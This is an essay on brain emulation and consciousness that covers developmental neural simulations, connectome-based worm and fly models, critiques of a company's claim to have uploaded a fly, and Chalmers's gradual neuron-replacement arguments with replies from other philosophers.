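Whole-cell modellers have not tried to simulate an embryo. People who simulate growing neurons mostly leave out the inside of the cell and start from its visible behaviour. De Schutter (2023), in *Efficient simulation of neural development using shared memory parallelization*, notes that researchers have published rather little on simulating neural growth, and that most detailed models of neural networks get their wiring from random rules instead.

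NETMORPH, a simulator from VU University Amsterdam, reproduces the shapes of neurons without simulating the mechanisms of their growth. *Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools* calls this a phenomenological model. NETMORPH's developers measured how the branches of real neurons lengthen and divide, and the program imitates those statistics. It can then place synapses where the branches of two neurons come close together.

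CX3D, from the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich, comes closer to simulating a mechanism. It builds neurons from spheres and cylinders with mechanical properties, in a three-dimensional space through which chemicals can spread. Each cell carries its own copy of a set of gene-like instructions and responds to its surroundings. In *Simulating Cortical Development as a Self Constructing Process*, Frédéric Zubler and colleagues used this approach to grow a layered piece of simulated cortex.

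In *Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks* (2014), Bauer, Zubler and colleagues used CX3D to grow a working "winner-take-all" network from a single cell. Such a network responds to its strongest input and suppresses the rest. The starting cell has five "genes", each a number representing the concentration of a substance. One of these concentrations rises while the cell and its descendants divide. When it reaches a threshold, each cell randomly becomes either an excitatory neuron, which makes other neurons more active, or an inhibitory one, which makes them less active. Some cells go through a second round of division before becoming neurons.

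The neurons then release chemicals that the tips of growing axons sense. An axon that grows too far from any source pulls back until the signal is strong again, so axons end up near neurons they could connect to. Synapses form where an axon passes close to another neuron's dendrite, a branch that receives signals.

Electrical activity adjusts the strength of these synapses. At first, a neuron that fires too much weakens its excitatory inputs and strengthens its inhibitory ones, and a neuron that fires too little does the opposite. Later, waves of input like those in the developing retina strengthen some connections and weaken others. In real brains, many of the weakened synapses disappear, which neuroscientists call pruning.

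| Step | What the program computes | What the researchers set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Division | When the gene-like substance reaches its threshold | The gene network, the length of the cell cycle, and settings worked out from the number of cells they wanted |
| Cell type | Each cell's random choice | Probabilities that give about four excitatory neurons to one inhibitory |
| Position | Nothing | Random placement |
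| Axon growth | Each axon's path through the chemical signals | Speeds, thresholds and chances of branching |
| Synapses | Which neurons come close enough | The rule that closeness makes a synapse |
| Synapse strength | Changes due to activity | The learning rules, target firing rates and input waves |

One of the resulting networks had 250 neurons. On average, 84% of the synapses onto a neuron were excitatory, close to the proportion anatomists find in real cortex, and Bauer and colleagues say this needed little tuning. But they had adjusted the growth settings to match measurements from cats. Each excitatory neuron also received about 155 excitatory synapses, compared with 3,500 in cats. The simulation shows that local rules can build a useful circuit, but it includes no DNA sequence, so it does not show that DNA produces those rules.

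Other models fill in some of the missing steps. *Creative Destruction* uses CX3D to form cortical layers and includes cell migration and cell death. *A hybrid computational model to predict chemotactic guidance of growth cones* models calcium and other signals inside the axon's tip, which can make the axon turn away from a chemical that normally attracts it. At the scale of the whole brain, physics matters as well as genes. Scientists still poorly understand how uneven growth turns into the folds of the human cortex, according to *Biophysical modeling of anatomically realistic prenatal cortical folding development*. No existing program combines all of these processes, let alone computes them from a genome.

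### From one bacterium to a fetus

A rough calculation shows how far the 2026 cell model is from a human pregnancy. Its 50 runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours, or 300 per cell cycle. Suppose that:

- computing cost grows in proportion to the volume and the length of time simulated
- Syn3A is a sphere with a radius of 200 nanometres, so its volume is about 0.034 cubic micrometres
- development from fertilization to birth lasts 266 days, or about 3,650 of Syn3A's cycles
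- the embryo, and later the fetus, has an average volume of 0.8 litres over that time.

That average volume is equal to about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ bacteria, so the total cost is

2.4 × 10¹⁶ × 3,650 × 300 ≈ 2.6 × 10²² GPU-hours.

A billion GPUs would need about three billion years to run the simulation. If the cost of computing halved every two years, then in about 90 years the simulation would cost what a billion GPU-hours cost today, but nobody knows whether costs could keep falling for that long.

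The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Simulating only the brain in full detail would reduce the computation by a factor of roughly ten, and better algorithms might reduce it much more. But human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes and a far more complicated interior than a bacterium, so each cubic micrometre would probably take more computation to simulate. The calculation also assumes that the reaction rates are known, but biologists have not measured them for most human proteins.

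Programmers would need far less computing power if they treated each cell as a single unit, as CX3D does. But they would then have to decide which of the cell's details to keep, and avoiding that decision is one of the main reasons for simulating molecules.

### Swampman

If the engineering succeeded, a simulated brain grown from an egg would have a history, unlike one that programmers had typed in, and some philosophers think minds need a history.

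Donald Davidson gave the best-known example in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and moves into his house, and nobody notices any difference.

Davidson argued that Swampman cannot recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. On his view, Swampman also cannot mean "house" by the word "house", because he never learned it from seeing houses or talking to people about them. Davidson could not see how Swampman had any thoughts. His argument concerns thought and meaning, and it leaves open whether Swampman would feel pain if he stubbed his toe.

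Fred Dretske went further in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). In his view, experiences are states that represent the world, and they can do this only because evolution gave the senses that function. A heart likewise has the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive, and a heart too diseased to pump still has that function. Nothing in Swampman has a function in this sense, so Dretske accepted that Swampman would have no experiences.

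Most of the positions on simulated brains imply the opposite. Chalmers's view makes consciousness depend on a system's current organization, and IIT makes it depend on the system's current causal structure. Swampman matches Davidson in both. He also has living neurons and a metabolism, so biological naturalists have no obvious reason to exclude him. When Swampman stubs his toe, his brain receives the same signals that Davidson's would, and it is hard to believe that he feels less pain because he has no ancestors.

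David Papineau, who also explains mental content by evolutionary history, has replied that intuitions about such a strange case should not decide the matter. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O without asking whether people could imagine it being something else, and consciousness might similarly turn out to have a historical nature. This is a fair defence against the charge that Swampman refutes the theory, but it gives no reason to believe the theory.

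The same problem arises for simulated brains. Suppose programmers grow a simulated girl to the age of five and save the state of the program in a file. Elsewhere, by an extremely unlikely coincidence, a random-number generator produces an identical file. Two identical computers then run the two files with the same inputs. If experience depends on history, the first girl might feel pain when she scrapes her knee while the second feels nothing, even though the computers go through the same steps and nobody could detect the difference by inspecting them. This seems to be a serious problem for the historical view. If experience depends only on the present, then growing a brain is one way to obtain the right state, and any other way would work as well.

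The historical view doesn't rule out every simulated brain. A scanned copy gets its states from a person who had a history, much as a photocopied letter gets its meaning from the original. The girl grown in simulation has a genome that evolution shaped, and she has learned things since. Davidson's argument would raise a different problem for her. She learned the word "house" from simulated houses, so it might refer to those and not to ours, which would affect what she was thinking about more than whether she was thinking.

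### Brain organoids

Biologists can already grow human brain tissue outside the body. In 2013, Madeline Lancaster, Jürgen Knoblich and colleagues described brain organoids, pieces of tissue a few millimetres across that develop from human stem cells. Researchers supply nutrients, a gel to support the tissue, and often chemicals that steer its development. They do not need to know how each protein folds or how fast each reaction goes. A gene that biologists do not understand still functions in the tissue, whereas a whole-cell model could not include the effects of that gene's protein until someone discovered what the protein does.

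An organoid is still a poor copy of a brain. It usually has no blood supply, which limits its size, and it has no body, few if any sensory inputs, and only parts of a brain's layout. A successful simulation of development would have a brain's complete layout and a simulated body, but no living tissue. A computational functionalist would therefore take the simulated child's pain much more seriously than any pain in an organoid. A biological naturalist might well doubt that today's organoids feel anything, but would regard them as the right kind of material.

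The organoid and the simulated brain both grow from a human genome, so growth alone cannot explain why anyone would treat them differently. The explanation has to be that chemical reactions build the organoid, while a computer only calculates the reactions that would build the brain. For example, Thornburg and colleagues' simulated cell takes in 15,000 glucose molecules per second, but the computer running it consumes no glucose.

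By simulating molecules, researchers avoid having to guess which details of a neuron matter. Someone who copies a brain from a scan has to decide whether to record only the connections or also the receptors, the supporting cells and the chemistry inside each synapse. An accurate molecular simulation of development would produce all of these, including features no one had thought to look for. If consciousness depends on how a brain's parts interact at the level of molecules or above, the simulation would almost certainly reproduce the relevant pattern of interactions. But it would do so by calculating the chemistry, and whether a calculation can do everything the chemistry does in a brain is still an open question.

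## The simulated worm and the simulated fly

Nobody has grown an animal's nervous system in a computer from its genes, but several groups have tried to copy fully developed ones. They start from a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the synapses between them. Most of this work is on the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In March 2026 the head of a start-up announced that his company had uploaded a fly, and later said the result was conscious.

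### Forty years with the worm's wiring

*C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge published its connectome in 1986. Gerry Rubin, who arrived there as a graduate student in 1971, recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the laboratory had bought a giant computer to automate the mapping. After about two years his colleagues realized it was far too weak, so they printed out the images and traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers.

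No one has yet completely emulated the worm. The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011. Its volunteers wrote one program to calculate how the worm's soft body bends when its muscles contract, and another to turn the connectome into a network of simulated neurons. In the project's early videos of a moving worm, the muscles followed a wave pattern that programmers had written, with no input from the neurons. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain.

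The map may show that neuron A makes ten synapses onto neuron B, but not how strongly those synapses affect B, or even whether they make B more or less active. The direction of the effect is hard to guess because glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, excites some worm neurons and inhibits others, depending on their receptors. Most worm neurons also don't fire the all-or-nothing spikes that human neurons do. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the amount of transmitter they release changes with it, so a programmer has to know how the two are related in each neuron.

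Neurons can also signal without synapses by releasing neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that can drift to cells not directly connected to the one that released them. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated worm neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides.

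Experience also changes the worm's nervous system. A worm that has gone hungry at a certain temperature will later avoid that temperature, and a map made from other worms does not include the change behind this behavior.

Programmers can fill these gaps by adjusting the unknown values until the simulation works. In 2024 a group in Beijing did this with BAAIWorm, a model of 136 of the worm's neurons with realistic shapes. They tuned the connections until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in real ones, and the simulated worm then zigzagged towards food like a living one. But different values can often produce the same behaviour, so a working simulation may not have the worm's own values. Deng's remedy is to identify the chemistry of every connection and record the whole nervous system while the worm behaves.

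### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet its simulations have been more successful. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the main one, which is based on FlyWire, a connectome of a female fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections.

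They treated every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which works like a leaking bucket. Input fills it, the contents drain away, and if the level reaches a mark, the neuron fires a spike and empties. For neuron i, the voltage vᵢ and the incoming signal gᵢ change as follows:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires at −45. The voltage leaks away over a time T of 20 milliseconds, and the incoming signal fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, gᵢ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by

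± W × (number of synapses from j to i),

with a plus sign if j is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. W is 0.275 millivolts. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses must deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The synapse counts come from electron microscope images of one fly. Software used the same images to predict each neuron's transmitter, and hence whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The electrical constants come from earlier experiments and models and are the same for every neuron. That left W as the only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues did not train the network on any task.

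The researchers tested the simulated fly brain mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. Activating the simulated sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in all 100 runs. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100. This is strong evidence that the fly's actual wiring produced the response.

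The model can also reveal effects that are hard to see on the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming. In the simulation, only one group strongly activated that neuron, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The other group also excites neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron, which may cancel the group's effect.

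Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. Most were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether a thirsty fly needs it to drink. Most came from a single screen of 106 types of neuron, in which the researchers used light to switch on one type at a time in living flies and watched the proboscis. The model was right about 101 types. But only 14 types made real flies extend the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. The model also correctly identified 10 of those 14 with one false alarm, which is more impressive. On the predictions outside the screen, its accuracy was 84%.

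These figures concern a few circuits for feeding and grooming, so they don't measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. Shiu and colleagues also do not expect the simulated firing rates to be accurate.

Some of the errors have the same causes as in the worm. The model wrongly predicted that the neuron type Usnea would have no role in feeding, and a follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model was also wrong about Phantom, an inhibitory neuron that inhibits another inhibitory neuron. In a living fly, this probably reduces the inhibition of feeding. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to reduce.

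### Eon's fly

Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a company that aims to emulate human brains. In March 2026 its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly's brain as essentially the model from 2024. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The two programs exchange data every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, and the firing of a few selected neurons steers the body.

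| What the viewer sees | What the fly's wiring contributes | What people trained or set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to food | Signals from taste neurons to neurons for speed and turning | Leg movements, from a controller trained to imitate walking flies, and how sharply a given signal turns the body |
| Grooming | Signals from touch neurons in the antennae to neurons that trigger grooming | The virtual dust, and a controller for the foreleg movements |
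| Eating | Signals from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | How MN9's firing moves the proboscis |
| Activity in the visual system | The circuit plan of 64 cell types | Connection strengths, from training on a visual task |

Eon calls the visual activity "somewhat decorative", because it has little effect on what the fly does. The company compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It had little choice but to treat the legs this way, because FlyWire covers only the brain, and the circuits that move a fly's legs are in the nerve cord, the insect counterpart of our spinal cord. More than 1,000 neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and Eon used only a handful.

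### Whether anyone has uploaded a fly

Wissner-Gross made much larger claims than those in the technical account. Futurism quotes him as saying that the video shows "a copy of a biological brain" and not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology. The contrast is misleading because, although Eon did not use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, its leg controllers had learned to walk by imitating flies. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted, also says that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure probably comes from the screen, since 101 out of 106 is 95%. If so, it concerns one movement of the proboscis.

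Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, who runs the Brain Preservation Foundation, was a private adviser to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he had urged the company not to say it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence, but the company ignored him.

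The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, published a detailed critique titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It describes the demonstration as a "puppet effect", in which the brain model only switches on movements that the body model already contains. The controller turns even a badly timed signal into a tidy step. The foundation suggests that a random generator, or a model of another animal's brain, could look like a fly in the same body.

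The critique is right about the walking. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically without a connectome, controlled by a network trained on recordings of real flies. The critique is less convincing about eating and grooming, because the pathways that trigger them come from the connectome, and experiments on living flies support the model's predictions about them. But the foundation also points out that the virtual world may offer only one sensible action at a time. If so, the video shows very little about how the simulated fly would choose between two.

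Eon largely agrees. It says the work does not prove that brain structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour, and it lists hunger, learning and hormones among the things mostly missing from the simulation.

### The male fly and the games

On 3 September 2026 a team from the Janelia Research Campus, Google and other institutions published a connectome of a male fly, covering about 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. Berg, Beckett and colleagues had released it in October 2025 as a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. A similar map of a female had appeared in June. According to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*, the scientists who made it found that local circuits for each body part control many of the fly's behaviours, so a simulation without the nerve cord lacks much of the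 circuitry that controls movement.

Within days, people were posting videos of "fly brains" playing the shooting game Doom, working in Minecraft and slicing blocks to music in Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most did not run the full path from senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one song, failed on others and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers attached a flexible trained network to the connectome or used training to change the connections themselves. Mineault says the connectome is irrelevant in such cases.

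*The digital sphinx* makes the same objection by experiment. It connected the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and used reinforcement learning to train the combination until it moved in a lifelike way. One reviewer at the journal eLife describes the paper's main purpose as dispelling Eon's claims by reducing them to absurdity. If a worm's wiring can run a fly's body after enough training, then realistic movement after training is no evidence that the wiring is right. The result doesn't count against Shiu's original model, which had no training and stopped working when researchers shuffled its connections.

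### Running the whole nervous system untrained

Two preprints from late 2026 tested what the wiring can do in a body without training. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from the female map, using the constants from the 2024 model. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and another turned the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. They placed 32 odour sources behind obstacles in nine arenas. On average, the simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. A network in which each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners reached 18%, and a random walk at the fly's speed reached about 7%.

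*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt the system and traced the navigation to a hand-written steering rule. The network contributed a single number, which represented how attractive the smell was. This is compatible with the earlier result, because shuffling the connections could spoil that number, and so the navigation, even though the neurons didn't compute a route. But the earlier result is weaker evidence than it seemed that a connectome can produce behaviour by itself.

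Muñoz Arias also ran the male and the female connectome in simulated bodies and labelled every part he had to add. In both, sugar made the proboscis extend without help. Pushing on a leg joint activated motor neurons that resisted the push. In the male, a looming shadow triggered a signal for take-off. But neither fly could stand up, and both tipped over when they tried to walk with all six legs on the ground. The wiring supplied reflexes and some rhythms, but walking and stable flight needed added controllers.

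Some of the missing pieces are known, including certain electrical connections between neurons. In a living fly, the large neuron that triggers an escape jump drives the jump muscle's motor neuron mainly through gap junctions, pores that pass electric current directly from cell to cell. The connectome has only 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons, and Minnick and colleagues found that no signal got through until they added an electrical connection by hand.

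Simulations can also get wrong whether a neuron excites or inhibits others. One pair of neurons in the fly's memory centre normally keeps the response to smells sparse by inhibiting other cells, but the software that predicts transmitters had classed the pair as excitatory. In the simulation, an odour activated 68% of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies. The misclassified pair explains only a small part of this excess. Minnick and colleagues had to weaken one class of connections to 15% of its original strength to reduce it.

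### How close is close enough

Linssen and Koene (2025), both of the Carboncopies Foundation, call the match between an emulation and its original "fidelity". In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, they propose measuring it with tests at two levels. Network tests compare firing rates, the gaps between spikes, how closely neurons synchronize, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Behavioural tests for a human emulation would include mazes, memory tasks and the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself.

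An emulation should match the original, including its limitations. If the original person was dyslexic, the emulation should be dyslexic too. A simulated fly that finds food faster than real flies would be a worse copy. A fed fly should also respond less to sugar than a hungry one, but the 2024 model cannot reproduce this difference because it has no hunger. Neural activity has to match as well as behavior, because a simulation might reach the food while far too many of its smell cells were active.

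Fidelity is different from level of detail. On Sandberg and Bostrom's list of levels, the fly models belong at level 4 (spiking neurons). BAAIWorm, with its realistic neuron shapes, is closer to level 5, which adds the electrical properties of each part of a cell. The level describes what kinds of parts a program contains, but those parts can have the wrong values, so Sandberg and Bostrom also list degrees of success. They place an emulation that at least produces typical brain states, such as sleep and waking, below one that shows the full range of a species' behaviour, and none of these simulated flies has shown even those brain states.

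More detail generally improves a model but requires more data and computing. Linssen and Koene note that if the program advances in time steps that are too long, neurons can start firing together for no biological reason. They also concede that nobody knows which tests are necessary or what score would be good enough, and that passing every test would still not guarantee fidelity. They assume that an accurate emulation would have experiences, so their tests assess whether a copy is faithful, not whether a faithful copy is conscious.

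### Mice and humans

Any laptop could run a simple model of the worm's nervous system, but researchers still cannot reproduce the worm's brain activity because they lack measurements. This is a good reason to doubt Wissner-Gross's claim that after the fly, the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind".

Scale is also a problem, though it is becoming less of one. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* compares estimates for mapping a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons.

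| | Wellcome Trust estimate (2023) | Estimate with newer methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing | $100 million |
| Time | Up to 17 years | About 5 years |

The newer methods include swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, labelling each neuron with its own colour, and using software to correct tracing errors. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect mapping the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, so the lower estimate may be optimistic.

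A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If the cost rose in proportion, the optimistic figure for the mouse would become roughly $120 billion for a human, and that would pay only for the wiring diagram. According to Asimov Press, an emulation also needs hormones, some cells other than neurons, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with use. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

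Computing power is less of an obstacle than data, at least for simple models. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team based the simulation on an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but it was not a copy of that researcher's brain. The scan was a million times too coarse to show a single cell, so the team had to guess the connections, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

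### An emulated fly as a candidate for sentience

Andregg said in an interview carried by Techyes that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense", because it can smell, see and taste. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Carboncopies takes no position, but argues that an emulation meant for uploading has to reproduce the brain's internal activity as well as the body's behavior. It adds that the simple neuron model leaves out chemical and metabolic detail that may be essential to a mind.

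Andregg's reason is weak. Eon itself says the simulated fly's vision hardly affects its behaviour. Detecting something also doesn't require experiencing it, since a smoke alarm detects smoke without experiencing it. The simulated brain is also almost entirely inactive. Strong stimulation of its sugar-sensing neurons makes only 455 of its 127,400 neurons fire, less than 0.5%, while a living fly's brain is active all the time. Even computational functionalists have little reason to think this network carries out the right computation for consciousness.

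A more accurate simulation would be harder to judge. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it has feelings, such that ignoring this possibility would be irresponsible, and is detailed enough to guide precautions. He thinks insects qualify. If someone emulated a fly closely enough to reproduce the brain mechanisms on which that judgement is based, the emulation would differ from the fly mainly in what it was made of. Birch argues that the emulation should also count as a candidate, because there is a realistic possibility that the material doesn't matter.

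A biological naturalist would reply that the material matters a great deal. But Birch is asking only for precautions, so she would have to be confident of this to defeat his argument. A closer match in behaviour might not persuade her, since a machine can copy another system's behaviour without copying its internal causes.

The argument doesn't apply to Eon's fly, which reproduces too little of a fly's brain. Birch told the same interviewer that nobody should ever say "uploaded animal", because whole-brain emulation leaves out the rest of the animal. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, said that at best Eon had uploaded some of the fly's mind.

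If someone builds an emulation that qualifies, precautions will matter more than they do for a single insect, because a laboratory studying injury could save a simulation of one injured fly and run it a million times.

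## Replacing a brain's neurons one at a time

The strongest argument that an accurate emulation would be conscious is a thought experiment in which the neurons in a living person's brain are replaced one by one with electronic parts. If the person's experience survives every replacement, a brain made entirely of electronics can be conscious.

The idea goes back at least to *The 'causal power' of machines* (Pylyshyn, 1980), a reply to an article from the same year in which Searle argued that running a program is not enough to give a machine understanding. Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing the cells in someone's brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He wrote that if Searle was right, the person would probably go on speaking just as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. He found this astonishing and counted it against Searle. The best-known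 version about experience, rather than meaning, is in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

### The fading argument

Many people find it absurd that a network of chips could feel anything, but it is just as hard to see how a hundred billion neurons could, and they do. Chalmers wanted to move beyond these conflicting intuitions, so he supposes, for the sake of argument, that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person (a system with the same functional organization) feels nothing. He then asks what would happen to the person's experience if chips replaced their neurons one at a time.

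Surgeons first replace a single neuron with a chip. Tiny converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes the neuron's response, and more converters turn the result back into signals that neighbouring neurons can use. When the surgeons replace a neuron next to the first, they can connect the two chips directly and remove the converters between them. They carry on until no neurons are left. If other brain cells affect the processing, the surgeons replace those too.

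The argument has five premises:

1. Every system in the series has the same functional organization, so it behaves in the same way and makes the same reports.
2. If the last system has no experience, then experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many.
3. It does not vanish at a single step.
4. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything he experiences.
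5. A conscious, rational person cannot be that wrong about his own experience.

Therefore the last system has experience.

Experience could vanish at a single step only if one neuron made the difference between rich experience and none. Surgeons could then turn a person's consciousness on and off by switching between that neuron and its chip. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers adds that surgeons could replace the crucial neuron in ten smaller stages. The same question would arise about those stages, and so on until the difference came down to some tiny component. He knows of no fundamental law of nature with such a discontinuity.

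He illustrates what fading would involve with Joe, who is about halfway through the series. At a basketball game, Joe admires the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, complains about the noise and says he has a throbbing headache. But the red looks pale pink to him, the crowd sounds like a distant rumble, and the headache feels like a faint twinge. Joe is sincere, and he reasons as well as anyone. In ordinary cases of fading experience, such as falling asleep, our abilities fade too, whereas Joe can still sort shades of red that all look the same to him.

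Some people with brain damage do make mistakes as large as Joe's. Patients with blindness denial, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that the damage has impaired how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's mind works normally.

He thinks Joe is much harder to believe in than a conscious silicon brain, but he does not claim to have proved that Joe is impossible.

### The dancing argument

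Even if the fading argument succeeds, a silicon brain might have different experiences from ours. Chalmers might see red where his silicon isomorph, looking at the same apple, sees blue. The people between them in the series could see intermediate colours as vividly as he does, so none of them would be badly wrong about their experience. Chalmers therefore needs a second argument:

1. Suppose that two isomorphs, one made of neurons and one of silicon, have very different experiences. Then somewhere in the series between them are two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.
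2. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth beside the neural version in one person's head, with a switch that puts one or the other in control.
3. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience, say from red to blue.
4. It would not change the functional organization, so the person would not notice.
5. A rational person who is paying attention cannot fail to notice such a large change.

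Therefore isomorphs have the same experiences.

Chalmers chooses a tenth of the brain because ten unnoticeable steps could not change anyone's experience from red to blue, so at least one of the ten must be noticeable. A tenth is also small enough to leave the person the same. If the switch replaced half the brain, an opponent could say that it created someone new, who had no earlier experience to compare.

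If the surgeon flipped the switch back and forth, the apple would alternate between red and blue while the person stared at it and noticed nothing. Chalmers finds this far harder to accept than fading, because the change is sudden and happens in full view. The argument also counts against the idea that silicon feels nothing, since flipping the switch would then make vivid experiences turn dim and vivid again.

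### Organizational invariance

Together, the two arguments support the principle of organizational invariance, on which systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences.

A description of a functional organization lists the parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs. It doesn't specify what the parts are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain. The two systems must also be in matching states at the time, because a man who is awake and his sleeping twin might have the same organization but different experiences.

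Chalmers accepts that a silicon brain without experience is conceivable and perhaps logically possible, just as a world without relativity is. He argues only that the natural laws of our world rule it out, which is why dualists can accept the principle.

The philosopher Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if every conscious system had to be made of neurons and similar cells, because the laws of nature may prevent other materials from having the right organization. So if the biology of neurons makes an exact replacement part impossible, we could not use the principle to work out whether chips can be conscious, even if it is true.

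### Whether the patient would know

Chalmers quotes a 1992 passage in which Searle imagines the operation from the patient's point of view. As silicon replaces more of his brain, the patient goes blind. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Unlike Joe, this patient knows that he is blind and has lost control of what he says.

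Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be having these horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the operation, when the patient was thinking about the basketball game. Searle surely doesn't believe that the silicon is having the new thoughts. Unless the patient has a soul that thinks independently of his brain, he cannot think "I'm going blind" while every part of his brain works as if he could see. This seems right, so if the patient's experience is disappearing, he must be like Joe and sincerely believe that nothing has changed.

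But Joe may be less implausible than he seems. Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that gradual replacement may be exactly the kind of case where we should expect people's reports about their experience to fail. The causes of the reports stay the same, so the person will make them whether or not experience continues. Chalmers predicts that if surgeons put the switch in his own head, he would report a constant shade of red, and he says this evidence would be hard to dispute. But everyone in the debate predicts the same report, so it would not favour either side and could show only that the chip does the neurons' job.

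In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) challenges the dancing argument with a case in which surgeons replace a visual area at the back of the brain, but the signals reaching the front from the back stay exactly the same. If people judge their experiences using parts of the brain further forward, the replacement would not change the signals those judgments depend on. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not absurd that the person's experience could change without their knowing.

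Someone who thinks the brain's material matters can also accuse Chalmers of begging the question. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block argues in a recent paper that functionalists have neglected a compelling alternative, that consciousness requires the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* illustrates the distinction with an AND gate, which switches on only when both of its inputs are on. A gate made of wires and one made of water pipes compute the same thing by different means. If experience depends on the means, while beliefs and reports depend only on the computation, we should expect someone like Joe halfway through the operation. Assuming that nobody could be like him means assuming that experience always goes along with the computation, which is what Chalmers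 set out to prove.

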